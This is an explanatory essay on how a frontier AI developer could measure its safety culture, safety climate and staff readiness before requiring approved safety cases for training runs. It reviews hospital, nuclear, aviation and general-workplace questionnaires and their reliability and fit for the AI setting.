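# Measuring an AI developer's safety culture before adopting new safety processes

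## What is measured, and why before the change

Before an organisation introduces a new safety process, it can measure how its people treat safety in general and whether they are willing and able to make this particular change. Most experience with these measurements comes from hospitals, aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight. AI developers have begun to borrow safety processes from the same industries, so they face the same measurement problem, but each lesson needs an argument for why it applies to them.

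Suppose a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, already has a frontier safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Management now wants to add a rule that no large training run starts until senior staff have approved a safety case for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The developer would require the argument earlier, before the model exists in its final form.

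Following the rule takes time, and a team with a deadline can get around it in several ways. It can split one large run into smaller ones that each fall below the threshold. It can call a new run the continuation of an old one, copy the last safety case and change the model's name, or start the run and file the document afterwards. While management can still change the rule, the staffing or the starting date, it has to find out whether its staff will follow the rule or work around it.

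OpenAI has already taken this step. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing model releases.

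The operational rules show how much people must do under such a process. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that another team member must write a dissent report, checking the finished safety case for flaws and estimating the risk independently, and that the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A company can write these rules in a week, but a junior researcher may still be unwilling to sign a dissent report that delays a colleague's run. Four different concepts bear on that willingness.

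### Culture, climate, readiness and psychological safety

Safety culture means the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The term comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in its report on the review meeting after the Chernobyl accident, and used it again in a 1988 report on basic safety principles. Neither report settled what the term meant or how to assess it. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that nuclear plant safety issues take priority over everything else and get "the attention warranted by their significance".

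The IAEA has since widened the wording from nuclear plant safety to "protection and safety". ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a radiological protection glossary entry, traces the wider version to a 2016 IAEA standard. Nothing in that version is specific to reactors, so an AI developer could adopt it unchanged. The word "warranted" would be difficult to apply, because two researchers at the developer may disagree sharply about how dangerous the next training run is, and each can claim in good faith to give the danger exactly the attention it deserves.

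The British rail safety body RSSB, in *What is safety culture?*, finds no universal definition or model. The alternatives it lists include a much shorter definition than the IAEA's, from the Confederation of British Industry, "The way we do things around here". The IAEA advisory group's definition is more useful for measurement because the group also explained how to get from definition to evidence. The group argued that attitudes are intangible but have tangible results, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes. It also split safety culture into two components, the framework that management sets up and the response of staff to that framework. The developer's rule, templates and vetoes all belong to the framework, and the uncertain part is how staff respond to them.

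The group warned that anyone who reads a description of good safety culture is likely to reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added detailed descriptions of what an assessor should expect to find, and an appendix of questions for self-examination, which it did not intend as a yes/no checklist. An AI developer should expect the same reply from its own managers, which is a good reason to collect answers from people who do not write the safety policy.

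An IAEA leaflet on safety culture describes visible behaviour as the surface of a culture, with shared basic assumptions beneath it that an assessor has to infer from what people do and the norms they express. Employees can seldom report an assumption that everybody around them holds, but they can report how much priority they perceive safety to have at a given moment. These perceptions are called safety climate, and they are the part of culture that questionnaires can measure.

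In *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, Judge, Mosher and Simpson credit the first formal definition of safety climate to Zohar's 1980 study of 20 Israeli factories. They quote his definition: "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environment". "Molar" means taken as a whole. Workers combine many small observations, such as what a foreman does when a safety check would delay an order, into one general picture of what matters in that workplace. Zohar built a 40-item questionnaire to measure this picture. At the AI developer, the corresponding observations might concern what happened the last time somebody asked to postpone a run.

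Culture and climate concern safety in general, whereas readiness for change is how willing and able an organisation's members are, together, to carry out one specific change. In *Predicting implementation from organizational readiness for change*, a study protocol for US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and clinics, Helfrich, Blevins and colleagues describe readiness as psychological, behavioural and structural preparedness. It covers whether staff think the change is possible and desirable, whether leaders make it a priority, whether people have room in their schedules and budgets, whether goals and roles are clear, and whether anyone tracks progress. Weiner's theory of readiness reduces the psychological side to change commitment, the shared resolve to carry out the change, and change efficacy, the shared belief that the organisation can do so.

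Psychological safety is the shared belief that people can speak up at work without being punished. "Safety" here means the safety of the person speaking up, not that of reactors or models.

These four can diverge, and at the AI developer they plausibly would. Suppose that researchers there care a lot about safety and believe that management would hold back a dangerous model. Their climate scores are high, but hardly any of them has written a safety case, and the safety team has only three people to review every run. Readiness is low because the company lacks the means. The researchers' concern for safety may also lower it, because some of them think that a safety case is paperwork and that the same hours would do more good in adversarial testing. A manager who read only the climate scores would expect the new process to be easy to introduce, but would meet principled opposition.

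A developer could also be ready for the change but have a weak safety culture. A product-minded company with good project managers might announce the rule, hand out a template and assign staff. Readiness is high because nobody objects and everyone believes that the company can do it, but everyone also knows that the release date always takes priority. Such a company would probably adopt the rule quickly and reduce it to a formality within months.

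Climate can also improve without a change in culture. If management pauses several training runs after a serious incident, staff who answer a questionnaire that month may truthfully report that safety comes first, even if their habits in a normal quarter have not changed. Psychological safety can vary independently of both. Engineers at one company may say openly in meetings that safety ranks behind the schedule and suffer no harm for it, yet change nothing. Staff at another may rate management's priorities highly but still avoid writing a dissent report about a vice-president's project. Such fear also makes the other measurements less reliable, because people who do not trust the promise of anonymity have a reason to give flattering answers.

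### Adoption, fidelity and compliance on paper

The outcome the developer cares about also needs careful definition. Adoption is whether, and how widely, people use a new process. Fidelity is how closely the process in use matches its design. Compliance on paper means that the right documents exist, regardless of what people did.

Suppose the developer carries out ten large training runs in the year after the rule takes effect, and the files hold an approved safety case for all ten. Compliance is complete on paper, but four of the runs began before their safety cases were approved. Adoption, counted as the share of runs that waited for approval, is six in ten. In three of those six, the author of the dissent report had copied the previous one and the training team had answered it with a single line, so only three runs went through the process as its designers intended. Helfrich and colleagues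 measure a new clinical practice in a similar way, by the proportion of users who have put it into practice or the proportion of cases in which it occurred.

The nuclear advisory group addressed paper compliance in 1991, writing that good practices are essential but not enough if people apply them mechanically. Duties that matter for safety, it said, also require alertness, thought, knowledge, judgement and a sense of accountability. Safety cases are especially prone to this failure because the process produces a document, which can be just as long when its argument is weak.

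Helfrich and colleagues distinguish how effectively an organisation carries out a change from how much good the new practice does once it is in place. A developer could follow a new process exactly as intended, writing an honest safety case for every run, and still miss the danger if nobody yet knows how to argue soundly about a model that is still in training. Readiness affects how well the developer carries out the change, but no measurement of staff attitudes can establish that safety cases are the right process to introduce.

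### The vocabulary of measurement

Questionnaires on all these subjects share some technical terms. An item is a single statement or question, such as "In my team, a run would wait if its safety case were not finished." On a five-point agreement scale, respondents mark each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A scale score is the average of a person's answers to several items on the same theme, so someone who marks four items 4, 4, 3 and 5 scores 4.0. ("Scale" therefore means both the row of five answers and the group of items.) Reliability is how consistently a questionnaire measures whatever it measures. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome.

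A questionnaire can give consistent results without predicting behaviour. Staff may agree in every survey that safety cases matter, and the company may then file half of them late. The questionnaire would have measured something other than future behaviour, perhaps loyalty to the company. For this reason, Helfrich and colleagues regard predictive validity as the indispensable test of a survey, and they give an objective change in behaviour as an example of a suitable outcome. For the safety-case rule, that could be measured by comparing the date of approval with the date the run started.

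### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a measurement taken before the change, to compare with later ones. It rests on the assumption that the factors behind a successful change are already visible when the effort begins, a view Helfrich and colleagues attribute to some organisational scholars. If that is true, the developer can use a baseline in three ways.

Measuring readiness before the change can help forecast how well the company will adopt a new safety rule. Low readiness across the company would be a reason to postpone the rule or to try it on one team first, and high readiness would be a reason to go ahead. This use depends on the measure's predictive validity, meaning how well readiness scores predict adoption.

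Measuring safety culture before the change can also locate weak points, and a less proven survey may be good enough for this. If most of a training team disagrees that it has time to write a safety case, management can give the team more time or a specialist writer, even if nobody knows whether the total score predicts anything. Team-level answers matter more here than the company average, because an average of 3.7 may combine a willing safety department with a hostile training team, and the training team is the one that has to wait.

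A baseline makes later change measurable. A climate score of 3.8 a year after the rule took effect is an improvement if the earlier score was 3.4, but a decline if it was 4.1. Even with a baseline, the difference cannot be attributed to the rule alone, because an incident, a change of leadership or a rival's new model in the same year could change the answers as much.

Asking staff afterward to recall conditions before the change cannot replace measuring them at the time. Helfrich and colleagues warn against surveying people about their preparedness and the outcome together, after the event. By then respondents know how things went, and their general impression, good or bad, influences all their answers, which psychologists call the halo effect. At the developer, staff who had watched the rule succeed would tend to remember that management backed it from the start.

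Readiness and climate are best measured at different times. People cannot judge their readiness for a change they have not heard of, so the projects in Helfrich and colleagues' protocol survey staff who know about the planned practice but have not finished introducing it. For the safety-case rule, readiness questions belong between the announcement and the first run to which the rule applies. Climate questions are better asked before the announcement, because announcing a strict safety rule gives staff a new reason to rate the company's priorities highly. A developer whose rule is already in force can still measure both and track later changes, but it cannot compare the results with the period before the rule.

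## Questionnaires on safety culture

Hospitals, factories, nuclear plants and aviation bodies already use questionnaires to measure safety climate, though the designers usually call them safety culture questionnaires. Researchers have tested some of them on thousands of people. An AI developer could use one for its baseline, but they were designed for other workplaces. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a questionnaire validated at an AI developer, meaning one with evidence from that setting that its scores measure what they are supposed to measure.

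### How researchers build a questionnaire

Questionnaire designers start with far more questions than they need. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) describes how a survey of airline crews was adapted for hospital staff. Researchers had created the airline version after finding that most airline accidents came from breakdowns in teamwork, speaking up, leadership and communication. A quarter of its items also worked in medicine. More than 100 new items came from discussions with healthcare staff and experts, guided by two existing models of medical risk and quality.

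The designers then check whether people understand the items as intended. In *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues did this for the US government's hospital survey. They held telephone interviews with 56 hospital staff, who first filled in a draft and then answered follow-up questions about it.

Piloting a questionnaire on a real workforce shows which items are useless. Sorra and colleagues looked for items that more than 90% of respondents answered favourably, because such items can hardly distinguish one hospital from another. They also considered dropping any item that more than 30% of respondents left blank or marked "does not apply" or "don't know". At an AI developer, more than 90% of respondents would probably agree with a statement such as "Safety is important to our mission", whether their teams were careful or careless.

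Factor analysis identifies items whose answers are correlated. Suppose that 300 employees answer four items. Those who agree that managers would delay a release also tend to agree that managers pay for safety work. Those who feel free to question a colleague also tend to say that they report their own mistakes. But employees' answers about managers are only weakly related to their answers about speaking up. Researchers would then infer two underlying factors, which they might name "management commitment" and "openness". Each item has a loading, which measures how strongly it is related to its factor. A loading of 0.8 means that the factor accounts for 0.8 squared, or 64%, of the variation in answers to that item.

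Exploratory factor analysis derives groups of items from the answers, while confirmatory factor analysis tests whether the answers fit groups that the researchers have already specified. The derived groups can differ from the themes the designers expected. Sexton and colleagues wrote items on four themes, but the answers to the items on one theme, organisational climate, consistently separated into perceptions of management, working conditions and job satisfaction.

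Designers usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. For *k* items with an average correlation *r*, standardised alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Three items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.75, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.2 give 0.71, so a long scale can pass even if its items have little in common. A high alpha also does not prove that the scale is about safety.

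### Two questionnaires for hospitals

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, released its Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey in 2004. It brought out version 2.0 in 2019 and encourages hospitals to use that one, according to its *SOPS® Hospital Survey* page. Everyone from surgeons to receptionists and cleaners can answer. The survey has 40 items, of which 32 form ten measures:

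- teamwork
- staffing and work pace
- organisational learning
- response to error
- support from supervisors
- support from hospital management
- communication about error
- communication openness
- reporting of safety events
- handoffs and information exchange

One item asks whether staff feel that the unit holds their mistakes against them. Respondents answer on a five-point scale of agreement or frequency, and the score is the percentage of favourable answers. Disagreement counts as favourable when the statement is negative. If 80%, 70% and 60% of staff answer a measure's three items favourably, the measure scores 70%. In the final pilot, with 4,345 respondents at 25 hospitals, Sorra and colleagues found Cronbach's alphas between 0.67 and 0.89. The measure of staffing and work pace had the lowest alpha, but the researchers kept it because they considered the subject too important to drop.

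In an earlier pilot at 44 hospitals in 2017, Sorra and colleagues randomly gave staff within the same units either the 2004 survey or a draft of its replacement. Scores on the draft were 17 percentage points higher on average. Because the versions were assigned at random, the gap came from the questions and answer options, not the hospitals. The designers returned to older wording in places, but in the next pilot most items still scored higher than before, by an average of seven points. An AI developer that rewrote its questions between the baseline and the follow-up could report a large improvement even if nothing had changed.

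Survey results also depend on the scoring rule. In *Ready for change?*, Ivert, Freyland and colleagues (2026) used the AHRQ survey much as an AI developer would, as a baseline at seven Swedish labour wards that were about to introduce a routine of short team meetings during childbirth. They averaged the answers, which ranged from 1 to 5, instead of counting the favourable ones. Ten answers of 4 have an average of 4.0, as do five answers of 5 and five of 3, but 100% of the answers are favourable in the first case and only 50% in the second. A developer should choose one rule before it sees the answers and use the same rule when it repeats the survey a year later.

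The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire is for everyone who influences or is affected by the working environment of a clinical area, such as an intensive care unit. The form has 60 items, but only 30 are in the final statistical model. Those 30 cover teamwork climate, safety climate, perceptions of management, job satisfaction, working conditions and stress recognition, which is whether people admit that stress impairs their own performance. One item asks whether it is difficult to discuss mistakes in the unit. Answers run from 1 to 5, with the scores for negatively worded items reversed. Sexton and colleagues report averages and the percentage of people who agree slightly or strongly.

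A total of 10,843 staff in 203 clinical areas in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand answered the questionnaire. Its reliability was 0.90, measured with Raykov's rho, which, unlike alpha, does not assume that every item is equally closely related to its factor. One in five respondents reported difficulty in speaking up about a problem with patient care, but the proportion ranged from none of the staff in some clinical areas to half in others.

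### A questionnaire for any workplace, and the nuclear traits

NOSACQ-50, the Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire, is used across industries. Researchers developed and first validated it in all five Nordic countries. The Danish working-environment research centre NFA (2026) counts more than 950 studies and 140,000 respondents from all sectors, and offers the questionnaire in over 50 languages.

The 50 items of the Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50) cover seven dimensions. Three concern management: how much priority it gives to safety, whether it involves workers in safety decisions, and whether it treats people fairly after accidents. The other four are workers' own commitment to safety, their refusal to accept risks, communication and trust among colleagues, and trust in the safety systems. One item is about whether management encourages people to follow the safety rules even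 when the schedule is tight, and another is about whether workers break the rules to finish on time. Respondents choose from four levels of agreement, with no neutral option, and the score for each dimension is an average.

The nuclear industry has taken a different route and agreed on a list of traits before anyone settles on questions. The IAEA's Harmonized Safety Culture Model of 2020 names ten. Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey*, reproduce them with their definitions:

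- **Individual responsibility:** everyone is personally accountable for safety.
- **Questioning attitude:** people watch for assumptions, anomalies and conditions that could harm safety, and voice their concerns.
- **Communication:** what people tell each other keeps attention on safety.
- **Leader responsibility:** leaders show commitment to safety in their decisions and behaviour.
- **Decision-making:** decisions are systematic, rigorous, thorough and prudent.
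- **Respectful work environment:** trust and respect run through the organisation.
- **Continuous learning:** the organisation values learning highly.
- **Problem identification and resolution:** the organisation finds safety issues, evaluates them fully and resolves them promptly.
- **Environment for raising concerns:** staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation.
- **Work planning:** the organisation plans and controls work so as to maintain safety.

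The model has no prescribed method of assessment, so an assessor could look for the same traits in interviews or records. The list therefore has no respondents, scoring rule or reliability until somebody writes questionnaire items for it. The IAEA has a separate perception questionnaire for licence holders, which includes an item on whether people feel free to stop work when they are uncertain.

### The US aviation regulator's survey

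The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), turned the ten nuclear traits into a questionnaire for its own staff. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) recounts that the FAA had already surveyed its staff in late 2019, after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to assess the safety culture of all its aviation safety employees every year through 2031.

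The FAA's managers and other stakeholders wanted a survey that was quick, anonymous, scientifically sound and usable across the whole agency. Worthington and colleagues began with more than 700 items from 13 existing instruments, including NOSACQ-50 and surveys from NASA, the IAEA and the US nuclear regulator. Four researchers sorted the items under the ten traits and discarded those that did not fit, which left about 300. A separate group of specialists rated from 0 to 100 how well each item measured its part of a trait. Items that averaged below 70 were dropped, which left 146. Finally, representatives from across the FAA rated from 0 to 10 whether employees in their own group could understand and answer each item. Items that averaged below 7 were dropped, which left 75.

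The trial took place in one large division of the FAA during a reorganisation and changes of leadership. The survey was open for four weeks and closed in winter 2023. All 7,734 employees with at least a year's service received an invitation, and Worthington and colleagues kept responses from 2,879 (37.2%) of them. To save time, each person answered only two randomly chosen items per trait, plus questions about their job and the survey itself. Half of the respondents finished within 7.6 minutes.

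Worthington and colleagues published no scores for the ten traits, so outsiders cannot tell whether the division's safety culture was strong or weak. They did publish staff ratings of the survey itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents gave an average of 4.33 to the statement that it was user-friendly, but 2.67 to the statement that managers would make meaningful improvements because of it.

The second figure needs some caution because the published averages contain an inconsistency. The statement that the survey was unnecessarily complex has an average of 1.09 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.02, but the highest possible standard deviation for answers between 1 and 5 with that average is about 0.6. The analysis may have counted "NA/Don't know" as zero. If so, the true average for faith in managers would be higher than 2.67, because many staff may not have known what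 their managers would do.

On some subjects, notably how the organisation identifies and resolves problems, more than 20% of answers were neutral or more than 10% were "NA/Don't know". Worthington and colleagues thought that the items might not have applied to these respondents, or that they might have been reluctant to answer truthfully. They suggest following up with interviews or focus groups.

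Worthington and colleagues also could not test the questionnaire statistically, because nobody had answered all of it. Factor analysis needs people who have answered both items of a pair. Leader responsibility has 12 items, which form 66 possible pairs, so with random selection only about 44 of the 2,879 respondents would have seen any particular pair. At an AI developer with 300 respondents, only four or five would have seen it. They strongly recommend giving everyone the full set next time. At the pace of the trial, 75 items would take about 18 minutes, which seems acceptable for a baseline the company will use for years.

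The FAA survey's items were carefully selected, but there is no evidence yet that its ten traits form ten separate scales, so an AI developer could reuse its questions more safely than its scoring.

### Where these questionnaires break

A questionnaire can work in one setting and fail in another, because items that correlate in the first may not correlate in the second. Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011), in *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, note that very few safety climate questionnaires had shown a consistent factor structure in different contexts. The AHRQ survey has ten dimensions in the United States, but the Chinese version has nine, according to *Patient safety culture assessment in five public hospitals of Sichuan Province*. However, *Validation study of the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ) in public hospitals* found that the SAQ fitted answers from 27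 hospitals in northern China reasonably well, with alphas from 0.66 to 0.91.

All of these comparisons stay within medicine, and moving a questionnaire from a hospital to an AI developer is a bigger change. Questions about "management" might split there into views of the research leadership and views of the executives who set release dates. Averaging the answers would then hide a disagreement that the company needs to see. Sexton and colleagues could not check whether their factors held equally for different occupations. They found that the six factors described differences between individuals much better than differences between clinical areas. On one index of misfit, for which they accepted values up to 0.10, the model scored 0.04 within clinical areas but 0.17 between them. The poor fit between areas matters because an AI developer would want to measure differences between teams.

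Items about bodily injury are more obviously unsuited to an AI developer. NFA defines safety climate for NOSACQ-50 partly by what safety contributes to "the reduction of accidental injuries". A software engineer asked about accidents at work will think of physical hazards, such as those on the stairs or in the server room, and can truthfully give the company the highest score while it trains a dangerous model.

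An AI developer adapting a questionnaire would have to define "safety" as well as remove the word "injury". At an AI company, "safety" can mean blocking offensive output, protecting the model from thieves, or preventing a catastrophe, and people may rate the company differently on each. The definition would have to come at the start, where the FAA survey defines "leaders" and "individuals".

In the AHRQ pilot, five items on handoffs and reporting mistakes drew "does not apply" or "don't know" from more than 30% of respondents, most of whom had no contact with patients. Almost nobody at an AI developer sees the people a model might hurt, so many staff would be unable to answer questions that assume such contact.

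People also tend to give answers that look good. The AHRQ results suggest how much this may depend on the question. In the final pilot, 83% of respondents agreed that hospital management's actions showed that patient safety was a top priority. But only 55% rejected the statement that management seems interested in safety only after something has gone wrong, and only 44% agreed that managers regularly walk around the units to ask about safety. These questions differ in substance, so the tendency to give flattering answers cannot explain the whole gap. Still, respondents endorsed the broad praise much more readily than the specific observation, and a questionnaire made up of broad praise would have given a more favorable result.

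AI developers may face this problem more than hospitals do. Their staff often own shares in the company, and many know that a leaked survey result would become news. Specific questions about recent events help somewhat, because a respondent who wants to flatter the company has to misreport something that happened. To protect confidentiality, the FAA had an outside contractor hold the individual answers and released no results for groups of fewer than eight. That minimum would exclude many research teams.

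### What carries over to an AI developer

Questions about management commitment apply well to AI developers. The FAA questionnaire asks whether leaders put safety before production, an item taken from NOSACQ-50. A research director choosing between a safety review and a launch date faces the same choice as a factory manager. FAA employees are a closer comparison for a developer's staff than factory workers or nurses, because they judge documents and technical claims, and other people later suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Another item in the FAA questionnaire asks whether leaders explain their decisions when they go against professional advice, which would suit a company whose executives can approve a training run over a written dissent. A developer should also ask separately about immediate supervisors and top management, as the AHRQ survey does, because a team leader may support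 a delay that the chief executive would refuse.

Questions about speaking up need little adaptation either. The AHRQ survey has an item on whether staff speak up when someone with more authority does something unsafe, and the IAEA item on stopping work when uncertain could go to a training engineer unchanged. The reasons for silence might differ, though. A nurse may stay silent out of fear of the surgeon, and a researcher because colleagues regard a certain kind of worry as naive. Items that mention only fear of punishment would miss the researcher's reason.

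An AI developer can use the AHRQ survey's questions about learning from errors if it states which events count as errors. These questions cover whether staff hear about errors in their unit, whether they discuss how to prevent them, and whether anyone checks that the resulting changes worked. Hospital staff have a fairly settled idea of what an error is, but at an AI developer, one person might count a training run that started without its evaluations as an error, and another might call it a sensible exception. Without a stated definition, the survey will measure differences in how staff use the word. The FAA's item on adopting safety practices that have worked in other industries suits a developer that is about to adopt safety cases, although staff who dislike safety cases may have good reasons to disagree with the item.

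Production pressure may be the easiest topic to transfer. NOSACQ-50 asks about tight schedules, and the AHRQ survey asks whether supervisors want staff to work faster even if it means taking shortcuts. Both pressures exist at AI developers. The FAA survey asks whether the final decision-makers put safety ahead of competing demands such as politics and industry pressure, which comes close to asking about a race with rival companies. The AHRQ items on temporary staff are less useful, because a safety team of three may be overworked without having any temporary workers.

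Other dimensions would need new items:

- **Handoffs** at a hospital happen at shift changes and when patients move between units. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the point where a training team passes a model to the people who evaluate it.
- **Trust in safety systems** in NOSACQ-50 concerns the prevention of accidents at work. AI staff would have to judge whether the company's tests would reveal a dangerous capability.
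- **Refusal to accept risks** presupposes that workers recognise the hazard. AI researchers disagree about how large the hazard is, so the same answer can come from recklessness or from a considered opinion that the danger is small.
- **Secrecy between teams** is missing from all of these lists of dimensions. A researcher who may not see another team's results cannot question them, however free the company's culture is.

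Worthington and colleagues warn that their evidence does not extend to reworded items, and the 17-point jump in the AHRQ pilot shows why. Even replacing "patient" with "user" creates a new questionnaire, which needs its own interviews and pilot. One developer could probably carry out the interviews in a few weeks. Testing the factor structure is harder because it takes several hundred completed questionnaires. Sorra and colleagues had 25 hospitals in their final pilot, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, too few to compare whole organisations. Developers could test the scales together by pooling anonymous answers to the same items. Until they do, each can compare its scores across its own teams and years but has no outside benchmark.

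## Questionnaires on readiness for a specific change

Readiness questionnaires cover one planned change, such as requiring a training team to hold a run until senior staff have approved its safety case. Even an excellent climate score doesn't show whether the team will do this. Most readiness questionnaires have had little testing. A 2008 review of 43 instruments, summarised in *Measuring organizational readiness for knowledge translation in chronic care*, found that only seven had been systematically assessed for reliability and validity.

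The review also found that researchers disagreed about what readiness is. Some included money, staff and equipment, while others meant only what people think and feel. The review's lead author, the health services researcher Bryan Weiner, then proposed a theory that connects the two views.

### From valuing a change to carrying it out

*A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009) treats readiness as a shared state of mind made up of resolve (change commitment) and confidence (change efficacy). Money and staff influence that confidence, but Weiner does not count them as part of readiness.

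Commitment depends mainly on how much people value the change, which Weiner calls change valence. At the AI developer, one researcher may want safety cases because she fears a dangerous model, and another because he expects regulators to ask for them. Weiner suggests that different reasons may work as well as a shared one, provided that people value the change enough to commit to it. He thinks it matters more whether people commit because they want to, have to or feel they ought to, and he regards wanting to as the strongest form of commitment. A rule backed by vetoes and performance reviews can easily make people commit only because they have to.

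Efficacy depends on whether people think they know what the change demands, have the resources for it, and are in a situation that allows it. For the safety-case rule, they would ask whether anybody knows how to make a safety case for a model that does not exist yet, whether three reviewers are enough, and whether the company will wait while a rival prepares a release. Culture and past experience affect both efficacy and how much people value the change. If the company's last review process collapsed after two months, staff may see less value in a new one and doubt that they can run it.

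When commitment and efficacy are both high, Weiner expects people to start the change sooner, put more effort into it, persist through obstacles, and help beyond what their jobs require. As a result, they should use the new process consistently and skilfully. When readiness is low, he expects resistance or, at best, compliance. For example, if senior staff rejected a team's first safety case, a ready team would revise it and wait, but an unready team might look for a way to call the run a continuation of an old one.

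The two parts of readiness affect each other, because people who doubt their ability lose motivation, and people who dislike a task tend to underrate their ability to do it. But a team can have one without the other. For example, excellent engineers may be certain they could write good safety cases but not want to write any.

Readiness is also specific to a particular change. In Weiner's example, a healthcare organisation with good working relationships and a record of successful changes is ready for electronic medical records but not for a new appointment system. His theory is meant for changes that need many people to act together, not for those a person can make alone, such as a doctor starting to examine diabetic patients' feet. A safety case needs several people to act, because it requires an author, a critic, a training team that answers the criticism and leaders who read the result.

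Weiner derived all this from general theories of motivation and confidence, and he wrote that a proper test would need several organisations introducing a comparable change. He also warned that people can misjudge their abilities, especially without direct experience. This is a serious problem at the AI developer, where hardly anyone has written a safety case. If a few teams wrote one for a past run before the survey, their answers about efficacy would have a better basis.

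### The twelve items of ORIC

In Weiner's view, a suitable questionnaire would describe the specific change and ask about the group rather than the individual respondent. It would cover only commitment and efficacy, not their causes. Its efficacy items would fit the specific change but need little rewriting for another change.

Shea, Jacobs and colleagues (2014), in *Organizational readiness for implementing change*, built a questionnaire on these lines, with Weiner as one of the team. They named it Organizational Readiness for Implementing Change, or ORIC. Its statements begin "People who work here". Five concern commitment: whether these people are committed, determined and motivated to implement the change, whether they want to, and whether they will do whatever it takes. The other seven concern efficacy, and ask whether people feel confident that they or the organisation can:

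- get others invested in the change
- keep track of progress
- support people as they adjust
- keep up the momentum
- handle the challenges that arise
- coordinate the tasks
- manage the politics

On the usual five-point agreement scale, commitment scores run from 5 to 25, efficacy scores from 7 to 35 and the total from 12 to 60. People with the same total can have different needs. A researcher who gives every commitment item a 5 and every efficacy item a 2 scores 39 and needs help. A colleague who gives every commitment item a 2 can also reach 39, with 29 points for efficacy, but needs convincing. Shea and colleagues suggest keeping the two scales separate.

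The researchers developed ORIC in four studies. In the first, 98 students rated how well each draft item matched the definitions of commitment, efficacy and some of their causes. An item passed if its average rating for its intended concept was at least 4 out of 5 and at least 0.20 points higher than for any other concept. "We want to implement this change" failed because students rated it almost as good a match for valuing the change (3.32) as for being committed to it (3.47). The researchers kept it for further testing because they expected its meaning to be clearer in context. They also counted the item on tracking progress as a pass, although its published average is 3.54, below their minimum of 4.

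In the second study, 140 students each read one of four short descriptions of a hospital about to introduce electronic health records, and answered as they thought an employee would. Each description combined high or low commitment with high or low efficacy. In a factor analysis, the items formed the two expected groups, but two efficacy items, on momentum and on getting people invested, were more closely related to commitment. Shea and colleagues dropped both, leaving five items on each scale, with alphas of 0.92 for commitment and 0.88 for efficacy.

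The third study reused the same answers, treating the 35 readers of each description as that hospital's staff. The hospital described as high in both commitment and efficacy averaged 4.33 out of 5 for commitment, while the one described as high in commitment but low in efficacy averaged 3.21. This fits Weiner's expectation that doubts about ability weaken resolve, although the students were judging fictional hospitals.

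Only the fourth study involved real employees, 311 staff of international non-governmental organisations who answered questions about using mobile technology to monitor health programmes. The survey accidentally omitted the item on doing whatever it takes. The remaining nine items again formed two scales, with alphas of 0.91 and 0.89. The ten organisations with more than five respondents all averaged above the midpoint of 3 on both scales. The organisations hardly differed on efficacy. None of the four studies checked whether the scores predicted what organisations did later.

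A Danish team then tested ORIC on people with more at stake. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of the Danish version of Organizational Readiness*, Storkholm, Mazzocato and colleagues (2018) surveyed 284 staff of a hospital department that had to cut its beds by 36% and its budget by 10%, mainly by reducing nursing staff. They added an introduction explaining what "this change" meant. The two scales performed reasonably well once the researchers dropped the item on getting people invested, one of the two that had failed in the American study. They also found no Danish word that fully captures "committed", and the item containing it had the weakest relation to its scale. An AI developer whose staff come from many countries could have the same problem in English.

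These studies thus supported versions with nine, ten or eleven items, but not the full 12. Later versions also vary. *Cross‐Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Organizational Readiness for Implementing Change (ORIC)*, on nurses in China, uses ten items, five for each scale. *Implementing the organizational readiness for change survey*, on a midwifery programme in Sierra Leone, reports seven commitment items and five efficacy items, the reverse of the original. Anyone comparing a developer's score with a published one should first check which items the published score includes.

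### Questionnaires that include the causes

ORIC can show that a training team doubts its ability to follow the rule, but not whether the cause is a lack of time, a lack of skill or an indifferent manager. Other questionnaires include direct questions about such causes.

Helfrich and colleagues count structural preparedness as part of readiness, and Helfrich's questionnaire, the Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment (ORCA), is correspondingly broad. It covers evidence (how strong staff think the case for the new practice is), context (the leadership, culture and resources around them) and facilitation (the people and plans that help introduce the practice). Shea and colleagues describe ORCA as reliable and valid but much longer than ORIC. The evidence section would suit the AI developer because some researchers doubt that safety cases make training safer. A low score there might reflect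 a fair reading of the research, so trying to raise enthusiasm would not be the right response.

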